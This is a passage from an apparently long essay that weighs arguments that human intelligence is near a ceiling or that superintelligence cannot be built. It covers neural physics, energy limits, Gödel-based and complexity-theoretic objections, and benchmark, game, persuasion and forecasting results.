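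Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, agreed with much of Chollet's argument in a post on the blog Windows on Theory. He accepted that intelligence alone has rarely given anyone much influence, and cited William James Sidis, a child prodigy who led a sad life and achieved little. But he disagreed about the history of science. Chollet held that science progresses at a steady pace even as its knowledge and tools accumulate, and that physics, for instance, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Barak thinks science has been speeding up because it produces the means of doing more science. For example, quantum physics led to better computers, which then helped physicists.

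Barak also thought that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough. So he accepted that context matters but did not conclude that people are near a limit. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been steady, but blamed bureaucracy. Neither explanation is easy to test, because nobody has a unit for the amount of physics discovered in fifty years. Even a steady pace would be better evidence about institutions and the difficulty of the remaining problems than about the limits of thought.

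### How good a brain neurons can make

A separate argument is based on the physics of the brain. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the science writer Douglas Fox asks whether evolution could produce brains much better than ours out of neurons. Brains could be larger, send signals faster, or pack more neurons into the same space, but each of these changes soon brings serious drawbacks.

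A cow's brain is over 100 times the size of a mouse's, yet cows are no smarter. Species with larger brains usually have larger neurons that are further apart, so signals take longer to travel between them. Thicker nerve fibres would carry the signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles the energy it uses and raises the speed by only about 40 per cent. Thicker fibres also take up more room. If the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain grew enough to keep up with the rest of the brain, it would push the halves apart and cancel the gain in speed.

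Primates partly escaped this problem because most of their neurons stay small as the brain grows. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms. A rodent with the same number would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

Shrinking neurons further would make their signals less reliable. A nerve fibre fires when tiny gates in its surface open, and heat sometimes opens a gate by accident. A thick fibre has so many gates that one accident makes no difference, but in a fibre only 150 to 200 nanometres across, a single gate can set off a false signal. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that the thinnest fibres in the brain probably produce about six false signals a second, and would produce more than a hundred if they were slightly thinner. He concludes that the fibres in the brain's outer layer are close to the physical limit of thinness.

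Fox adds that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals all seem to have arrived at the same basic circuits for vision and memory, which may mean the design has little room left for improvement. However, crows and parrots have denser brains than primates, which shows that the primate version is not the best that neurons allow. Laughlin himself expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit.

This is a strong case that natural selection could not easily produce a much better human brain. It does not apply to machines, which use neither protein gates nor slow nerve fibres. Extending it to machines would require a limit that applies to every material.

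### The least energy a thought can cost

There is a candidate for such a limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree, and T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero. At body temperature, T is 310 and E is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

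Estimates of how much the brain computes are far lower, though they vary a lot. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec scaled up from the retina to get about 10^14 operations a second. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the brain's electrical activity in detail would take about 10^22.

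| Estimate | Operations a second | Erasures the energy budget allows for each operation |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 70 million |
| Carlsmith, middle figure | 10^15 | 7 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, detailed simulation | 10^22 | 0.7 |

The last row describes the computation needed to imitate a brain on a computer, so it does not show that the brain breaks the laws of physics. A computer would also need a huge number of operations to simulate a falling glass of water, even though the water is not computing anything.

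On Carlsmith's middle figure, the brain appears to use millions of times more energy than it has to. The programmer Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022) that this margin is mostly an illusion, and that the brain is close to the practical limit for any machine that erases bits as it works. He had several reasons:

- Landauer's figure is for erasing a bit very slowly and with no safety margin. A part that has to switch quickly and almost never fail needs something like 50 times as much.
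- The signal at a junction between two neurons does more than change one bit. It has an adjustable strength, so it acts like a small multiplication, and a digital circuit needs thousands of switching events to multiply two numbers.
- Signals have to travel. In ordinary wires and nerve fibres, the energy cost grows with the distance, and moving information around costs more than processing it.

A rough calculation shows how much these matter. Dividing 7 million erasures per operation by 50 for reliability leaves 140,000. If each operation is equivalent to 10,000 erasures, the remaining margin is a factor of 14. Communication then accounts for most of that margin. According to Fox, it uses four-fifths of the energy in the human cortex.

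The result depends heavily on the figure of 10,000. If a signal between neurons needed much less precision, a hundred erasures might be enough, and the margin would go back up to 1,400. The energy needed for wiring is also open to dispute. Light in a glass fibre can carry a bit for kilometres on very little energy, although converting the signal at each end takes too much energy to be worthwhile between neighbouring neurons. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in theory go below it, but nobody has built a useful one.

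Even if Cannell is right, his limit is on thinking per watt, and machines can use more than 20 watts. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Present chips are less efficient than brains, at least on Carlsmith's middle figure. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second on 700 watts, so it needs 35 times the brain's power for the same amount of arithmetic. At that rate, 100 megawatts would still supply the arithmetic of about 140,000 brains, ignoring cooling and other equipment.

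Cannell's argument is therefore mainly about energy use. It is evidence against the idea that a superintelligence could soon run on no more power than a light bulb. It doesn't settle whether a machine with the computing power of 140,000 brains would think any better than one brain, though the example of the cow is a warning that it might not.

### Tasks where chance sets the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more direct case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), based on tasks rather than the brain. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, they argue that there are relatively few real-world tasks in which people are limited enough for AI to far outperform them, as it has in chess. Many other tasks, they say, have a high "irreducible error" because the events themselves involve chance, and people are already near the limit this sets. They predict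 that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams and have simple automated tools.

Someone who knows that the bent coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time does best by calling heads on every flip, and will still be wrong 27 per cent of the time. That is the irreducible error, and a superintelligence with no other information would have the same error rate. In experiments like this, many people do worse because they try to match the pattern, calling heads about 73 per cent of the time. They are right on only 0.73² + 0.27² of the flips, or about 61 per cent.

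The same division applies to forecasts that give a probability. On the scale in Sotala's account of the superforecasters, where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and a random one 0.5, the average score is:

2p(1 − p) + 2(p − q)²

Here p is the true probability and q is the forecast. No forecaster can reduce the first part. The second part is the forecaster's error, which is zero when q equals p. For the bent coin, a perfect forecaster scores 0.39, which is worse than the 0.37 that ordinary forecasters averaged on world events. Someone who said 60 per cent every time would score 0.43. A forecaster with perfect judgement can therefore get a poor score. To tell from a score how near a forecaster is to the limit, someone would also have to know how much of an event, such as an election, is chance.

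Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is also hard to test on elections alone. Distinguishing the forecaster who says 60 per cent from the perfect one with reasonable statistical confidence would take about 190 coin flips, and few countries have held that many national elections. A test would need hundreds of different questions, and the result might depend on which ones the testers chose.

As with the weather, how much counts as chance depends on what the forecaster knows. The mathematician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues built a machine that flips a coin with the same force every time, and the coin always lands the same way up. A coin toss is unpredictable only to people who cannot measure how the coin leaves the hand. Elections may be partly like this, since a forecaster who could study every voter's past behaviour would be less uncertain than one who had only polls. But some uncertainty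 would remain, because a scandal in the last week may depend on things nobody could have measured.

In Smith's essay, the investor Clifford Sosin raises much the same worry that Hutter had about sped-up thinkers. He says a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster and more accurately, but cannot produce new facts. A machine that also ran experiments or commissioned surveys could produce them.

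A machine could also gain a lot from a slight lead in accuracy. A trader who makes 10,000 even bets and is right 51 per cent of the time will finish ahead about 98 times out of 100, while one who is right half the time is as likely to lose as to win. Anyone comparing their forecasts one at a time would hardly notice the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor write about whether AI will outperform people "meaningfully", but the size of a lead is a poor guide to how much someone gains from it.

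They make a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, where the obstacle is human resistance rather than chance. Someone who would lose their savings by agreeing has a strong reason to say no, however good the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions, but listeners have much less to lose by changing an opinion or raising a donation. Confidence tricksters talk some people out of their savings, so the limit is clearly above zero, but nobody knows how close the best tricksters come to it.

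Smith suggests that people may be near the maximum in everyday judgement. Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics, but he would sound like any other clever person when discussing where to have lunch, and Smith doubts that a machine could do much better. He is probably right about lunch, though perhaps because little is at stake. If the best restaurant is only slightly better than the one a sensible local would choose, even a much greater intelligence could add little, just as it could not improve on correct play in noughts and crosses.

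The argument from irreducible error is the best of these, because it identifies tasks where people may be close to the limit. It does not cover questions whose answers don't depend on luck, such as whether a proof is valid, whether a program runs, or how a given protein folds under given conditions. Von Neumann spent most of his career on problems like these. Someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about elections and still expect a machine to surpass von Neumann in mathematics by as much as chess programs surpass Carlsen.

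## The case that it cannot be built at all

Some critics think no machine can reach even the human level, which would also rule out a super-von-Neumann. Even if they are right, machines could still far surpass people in a few fields, as they already do in chess.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

The oldest of these arguments comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of mechanical rules for proving statements, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic. He showed how to write, for any such system, an arithmetical sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, so the sentence is true. Von Neumann heard Gödel announce an early version of the result in 1930, and within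 weeks he worked out that such a system cannot prove its own consistency either, which Gödel had already discovered.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines, and Penrose later developed the idea in several books. In outline, the argument is:

1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly the arithmetical truths that a human mathematician can.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so it is equivalent to a formal system and has a Gödel sentence.
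3. If the machine is consistent, it cannot prove that sentence.
4. The mathematician can see that the sentence is true.
5. So the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot, and the supposition was false.

The fourth step is the weak one. The mathematician can prove only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. If the system matches the mathematician's reasoning, this means knowing that human reasoning is consistent, which nobody has shown.

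Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge* quotes a 1996 talk in which Lucas tried to put this burden on his opponents. Anyone who offers a machine as a model of the mind, Lucas said, must first vouch for its consistency, because an inconsistent system would prove anything, including that 0 = 1. Once they have, he argued, we know that its Gödel sentence is true. But people can vouch for something and be wrong. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic that he believed was consistent, but Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it in 1902.

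*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) points out that Turing had already suggested giving up the hope of consistency. But the paper extends incompleteness to machines that make mistakes and later correct them, as mathematicians do, so occasional errors are not enough to escape it. The standard reply to Lucas still works for such a machine, because a mathematician would have to know that the machine ends up consistent. The paper also objects to Penrose's argument, which relies on a procedure that takes the description of any machine and returns a sentence that the machine cannot prove. A machine could follow that procedure too, so the paper concludes that the argument must contain an error, without identifying it.

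According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not find truths by any method they could know to be sound. Someone could agree and still think that mathematicians are machines whose brains follow a method that is too complicated to write down or slightly unreliable. Penrose replies that the procedures available to mathematicians should all be knowable. But a mathematician who can explain every line of a proof may not know how her brain came up with it.

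According to the survey *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), most philosophers and logicians find such arguments unconvincing but disagree about what is wrong with them. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness to language models, accepts that people have the same limits if their reasoning works like a finite formal system. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) claims that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense the mathematician David Hilbert originally intended. If correct, this would remove the supposed blind spot, but the claim is new, and the standard reply to Lucas does not depend on it.

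If Penrose were right, the brain would have to use some physical process that no computer can imitate, and known physics seems to contain none. Fox explains in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) that quantum computers can simulate any quantum system, and that ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers, though exponentially more slowly. Penrose expects the missing process to come from a future theory of quantum gravity. But if brains can use such a process, engineers might one day build devices that use it too, so even a successful version of his argument would rule out only computers.

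### Minds as systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, accept that the mind is entirely physical but deny that people can build one. They restate and defend the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, whose second edition came out in 2025:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a living body in natural and social surroundings.
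2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partly, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce the behaviour of human intelligence.

A complex system, in their sense, keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts, and has no stable set of possible states.

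Their formal argument uses the idea of ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances:

- The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05.
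- A player who wins and loses equally often shrinks by about 5 per cent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949.

If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000 because a few players win enormous amounts, while the typical player has about 50 cents. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge how any particular player was going to do.

Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem in machine learning, which fits a program to past examples. The usual guarantees apply only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. They think human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data do not reflect.

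Two lines of arithmetic describe the gamble completely, which makes it a strange example of the limits of mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that it does not generalise to real complex systems. A process can therefore be non-ergodic and still be described mathematically, so their argument depends mostly on their second premise.

Even if that premise is true, the conclusion may not follow. A machine might match what people achieve without containing an adequate model of a person, just as a chess program can beat Carlsen without a model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess has fixed rules and life does not. But the brain also has only the past to learn from, through evolution and experience. They say it can still respond well to new situations without preparation, and that intelligence is this ability. Since they are materialists, they must think some physical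 arrangement makes this possible. Evolution produced that arrangement without a mathematical model, so engineers who train systems and keep what works may not need one either.

They also reject the argument from brain emulation, which assumes that a computer can simulate any physical system. They call this assumption a conjecture. Emulating a brain would also require the equations and exact starting state of about 10^26 particles, along with everything the brain interacts with, and nobody could measure all that. Even a perfect simulation would show only one course of events and could not predict an open world.

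An emulation probably would not need to model every particle, because real brains keep working while heat constantly jostles their molecules. The point about a single course of events also does little to weaken Aaronson's argument, which requires only one course of events in which a simulated Einstein thinks. Landgrebe and Smith say they do not consider a complex system uncomputable once its dynamics are known. They call human-level AI mathematically impossible, but their argument is about what people can find out. It would show that people cannot build such a machine, but not that the machine is impossible in principle.

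### A proof about learning from human behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that thinking is a form of computation. They claim to prove that making a human-like machine by training it on human behaviour would take an impossible amount of computing, even in ideal conditions. They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who has perfect examples of situations paired with things that people might do in them. She can have as many examples as she likes and use any machine-learning method that anyone will ever invent.

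Her program A does not have to be a good imitation. It only has to meet this condition:

chance that A's behaviour is one a person might show ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |B_s| is the number that a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the description of s. If a person might do any of 5 things out of 100 possible ones, random choice succeeds 5 per cent of the time. The program has to beat that by ε(n), which may shrink as descriptions get longer, but not too quickly. A margin of 1/n² would be enough, which is one in a million for a description 1,000 symbols long.

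The proof connects Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of example strings of ones and zeros, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to tell which. Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, which means a fast method of solving it would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

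If Ingenia had a fast way to learn from any set of examples, she could apply it to these strings. She would know that they had a pattern if it produced a program that beat coin-tossing, and that they had none if it did not. Her method would therefore solve a problem that almost certainly has no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) also takes the result to mean that thought can still be explained as computation but cannot feasibly be recreated.

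Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the informal problem is about examples of human behaviour, while the proof requires a method that works on every set of examples a computer could generate quickly. Some of those sets are impossible to learn from, such as the outputs of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. Computer scientists already knew that no method can learn everything, and the proof does not show that human behaviour is one of the impossible cases.

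Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that ImageNet is impossible to learn, yet a neural network learned it well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Real data have structure, and a learning method can succeed if its assumptions match that structure. The network that learned ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to natural images. Human behaviour is also highly structured: people playing chess nearly always make legal moves. A proof of impossibility would have to describe that structure precisely and show that no method can exploit it.

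Someone could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour does contain the hard cases, because people can carry out any algorithm, including one that scrambles its input. Guerzhoy replies that people have small working memories and do long calculations on paper, and that learning becomes easier if the data include the written steps. If a person uses a secret key that the data leave out, nobody could predict the result, and failing to predict it would not be an interesting failure.

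I think Guerzhoy is right that the proof fails. He does not claim that human behaviour can be learned, and it may still be too hard to learn for some reason that nobody has found. Even a repaired proof would apply only to learning from human examples, not to brain emulation or to programs that learn by trial and error, as some chess programs do by playing themselves. A superintelligence also would not have to behave like a person.

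### Problems that double in difficulty

Another argument is that people could build a very intelligent machine, but it would gain little from its intelligence. For many important problems, every known exact method takes exponentially longer as the problem grows. If the difficulty doubles with each added element, as in Pinker's search through possible theories, a thousand times more computing power lets a machine handle only about ten more elements. The table shows how much this gain depends on the rate of growth for a thinker who can now handle 50 elements.

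| Extra computing power | Difficulty grows in proportion to size | Difficulty grows with the square of size | Difficulty doubles with each element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 50,000 elements | 1,600 | 60 |
| A million times | 50 million | 50,000 | 70 |
| A billion times | 50 billion | 1.6 million | 80 |

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern, attributes versions of this argument to the technology writer Ramez Naam and to Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft. Gwern sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

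1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to these hard classes.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So even the most intelligent AI will make little difference.

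Gwern disputes all five premises, starting with the first. Theorems about hardness usually concern the worst case and an exact answer, and people seldom need both. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion possible routes, but programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, because real maps are much easier than the worst case. By 2007 a program had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the best possible length, or less than five kilometres too long on a journey of 10,000 kilometres.

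An agent can also avoid the hard problem. Naam's example of a hard problem was protein folding, where AlphaFold succeeded without calculating the exact physics. Gwern mentions warehouse robots, which can follow lines painted on the floor instead of learning to see as well as people.

The argument seems right about some problems, such as breaking a strong code by trying every possible key. If the code has no weakness, no amount of intelligence is likely to help. But spies rarely try every key. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has got around strong encryption, such as stealing the keys or intercepting computers in the post to install bugs.

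The fourth and fifth premises fail wherever a small lead decides who wins. Gwern compares Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2,882, with Komodo, a chess program rated 3,358 in 2016. If there were no draws, Carlsen would lose about 94 per cent of single games and about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Myhrvold used the hardness of mathematical problems to argue that people would keep their jobs, but chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and machines already play both far better than people.

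Gwern accepts that extra computing power brings diminishing returns, and finds them in animals too. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and although each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, humans still came to control the planet. Aaronson, whom he quotes, adds that hardness theorems apply to human brains as much as to computers. To surpass us, a machine would only need better shortcuts than ours, not perfect solutions to hard problems.

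### Whether anyone could recognise a superintelligence

Some writers derive a limit from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns questions about which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No program can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is always the same. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that no general method could decide whether a machine is intelligent or whether it is safely contained.

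Fox thinks this conclusion does not follow. Suppose someone adds a pointless loop to a superintelligent program, so that it needs a century to choose each chess move. Its outputs are unchanged, so the two programs are equivalent for the purposes of Rice's theorem. But the slow one would lose every five-minute game, and a superintelligence is supposed to outperform people at fast games too. If so, superintelligence depends on how a program runs as well as on its outputs, and Rice's theorem does not cover it.

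Fox proves that Rice's theorem cannot settle any question that includes a time limit of this kind. The claim that superintelligence involves such a limit is a conjecture, because nobody has defined superintelligence precisely enough for a proof. So whether a general test for superintelligence could exist remains open. Such a test may still turn out to be impossible, because time limits do not always make questions easier. For example, no program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program's running time stays proportional to the square of its input's length.

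The lack of a general test would make it harder to guarantee how a machine would behave, but not necessarily harder to build one. No program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, yet programmers regularly write programs that they can prove will stop. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* argues similarly that an AI examining its own code needs answers only about the programs it is working on, and can try another design when the answer is "don't know". People could also recognise a superintelligence without a proof by watching what it does, as they recognise a strong chess player.

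### Human level but no higher

Fox also asks whether machines could reach the human level and then go no further. This could happen if every activity in which machines beat people were balanced by another in which people beat machines. He finds it unlikely, partly because the position gets harder to defend each time machines overtake people at something else. The position also assumes that the range from a mouse to Einstein covers nearly the whole scale of possible intelligence.

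A limit on computing power would not be enough to stop machines at our level, Fox argues, because better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware. He cites a rough relation from Bostrom:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If recalcitrance falls, the same effort can raise intelligence faster. But recalcitrance could also rise. If it doubled every year while effort stayed constant, and the first year added one unit of intelligence, later years would add a half, a quarter and so on, and the total gain would never exceed two units. The relation therefore allows for a ceiling, but it gives no reason to expect one at the human level.

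Fox's case rests on how odd a coincidence it would be for machines to stop at the human level. This could happen in some kinds of work, by Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about chance, because people and machines would both stop improving once the remaining errors were due to luck. But for machines to stop at the human level overall, most cognitive work would have to be like that, and mathematics and programming are not.

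### What test scores can settle

No test score could refute Lucas and Penrose, because a machine might prove more theorems than every mathematician in history and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence. For the same reason, their argument does not rule out a machine that outperforms von Neumann at the mathematics he actually did. Test scores cannot refute the results about Rice's theorem either, because they are pure mathematics.

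Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so success on problems of any particular size cannot contradict it. Language models already predict what people will write far better than chance, but van Rooij and colleagues also claim that such performance "cannot scale up". That forecast about real systems looks weaker each time larger systems do better on harder tasks. The complexity argument can also be tested against evidence, and results in chess, Go and protein folding have gone against it.

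Landgrebe and Smith make the clearest prediction, which is that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training data. They argue that high test scores often hide this failure. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. It found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them and found that leading models could reproduce some official solutions from memory.

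Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct answers, which the audit also found, make it look worse. Landgrebe and Smith give more weight to SWE-bench Pro, which includes code that the public cannot see. Leading models solved only about 23 per cent of it when it came out, compared with over 70 per cent for similar models on the older test, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder. Even 23 per cent is hard to explain if machines can only repeat what they have seen, but Landgrebe and Smith could answer that unseen code still resembles familiar code.

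They admit that faulty tests do not show that machines lack an ability, and that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent memorisation. They claim that no machine will *ever* have general intelligence, which a failure today could not prove. A machine that kept succeeding at new kinds of work, in surroundings its designers had not foreseen, would be strong evidence against this claim.

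## What machines have done beyond the human range

Chess ratings give the clearest measure of how much room there was above the best people. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a page by a group that studies past progress in AI, human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to Carlsen's record of 2,882. Stockfish, a free chess program, stands at roughly 3,650 on the lists that enthusiasts compile from games between programs. The weaker player's expected share of the points is:

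share = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

D is the difference in rating. When D is 768, Carlsen at his peak would get 1.2 per cent of the points, or about one draw in 42 games and no wins. The figure is approximate because programs seldom play serious games against people and the two rating scales may no longer match.

Such a lead would barely satisfy the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, applied to chess alone. If the median professional is rated 2,500, as in the earlier example, a machine would need a rating of 3,646 to meet it.

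Chess programs may not be able to get much stronger. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, even a perfect player could not beat Carlsen in a game where he made no losing mistake. If he drew one game in a hundred that way and lost the rest, he would score half a per cent, which would put the perfect player's rating about 920 points above his, at 3,800. If he drew only one in a thousand, the perfect player would be rated about 4,200. The best programs already draw with each other so often that organisers start their games from unbalanced positions to get some decisive results.

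Speed explains only part of the machines' lead. Machines first had the advantage in fast play. In 1994 a program beat Kasparov in a five-minute game, three years before Deep Blue won a match against him at normal speed. But in 2018 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, trained a network that picks a move from the position alone, without looking ahead. In fast online games against people, it played at about grandmaster level. Grandmasters do look ahead, so the network must pick better moves than they would without doing so.

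In Go, the gap is probably larger but harder to measure. DeepMind gave its program AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 in 2017, when the best professionals were near 3,700. At that gap, a champion would be expected to win fewer than one game in 5,000. But the program earned its rating mostly against other versions of itself, which tends to exaggerate differences. Handicap games are a better guide. In 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's top player, two free moves at the start and still won.

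Yet in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 out of 15 games against one of the best Go programs. Researchers had used another program to search for its weaknesses and found that the Go program failed to detect when an opponent was slowly surrounding a large group of its stones. Pelrine learned the trick and used it without a computer's help. The episode is a good example of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "strange intelligence", since an ordinary club player would have seen the danger.

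### Persuasion

Chess has fixed rules and no luck, so machines' success at it is little evidence of how they will do at tasks where people may already be close to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor named persuasion and forecasting as such tasks, and researchers now have results on both.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a revised and retitled version of the study of debate champions mentioned earlier. The researchers asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The table shows how many points further each kind of persuader moved people than the neutral chat did.

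| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13.9 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders in these experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

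The AI won mainly by saying more. Elite debaters wrote 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to do it, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did, so part of what persuaded people may have been the impression of a strong case.

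These results suggest that people are not near the limit of persuasion in text conversations, where typing speed holds them back, but they are not evidence that the AI chooses its arguments better than a champion debater does. Much of the difference might vanish in speech, since a person talking at an ordinary 150 words a minute says about 240 words in 95 seconds. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

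The same team tested whether AI could persuade people to give money. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence. This comes closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests. But giving part of a small windfall to a good cause is very different from handing over one's savings, and canvassers usually work face to face.

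### Forecasting

In February 2026 professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting contests, projected that machines would catch up with them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI was level with superforecasters on a changing set of questions. On 5 September an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

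Winning a cup takes luck as well as skill. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares these contests to exhibition matches rather than strict tests of one forecaster against another. He thinks AI generally has worse judgement than people but makes up for it with speed and capacity. It can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. People use judgement partly as a substitute for analysis they don't have time to do.

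Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would explain why AI forecasters are level with the best people, if chance accounts for most of the remaining error. But a machine that is still improving quickly would also be level with people for a while before passing them. Only the next few years of results can separate the two explanations. If AI forecasters keep improving and superforecasters do not, people were not at the limit.

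Betting markets offer an early hint that AI may forecast better than the crowd. The company FutureSearch had gained 6 per cent since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the market price. A steady profit would show that the crowd's forecasts could be improved, but three months is a short time. A developer at another company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but this was the sixth-best return in the exchange's history, and luck probably played a large part.

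The results also cover only ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that a policymaker would rather know how the chance of a stock market crash depends on who wins. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such conditional questions, though they had no recent measurements.

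### Mathematics

The claim that people are near the limit should be easiest to refute in mathematics, where luck plays no part.

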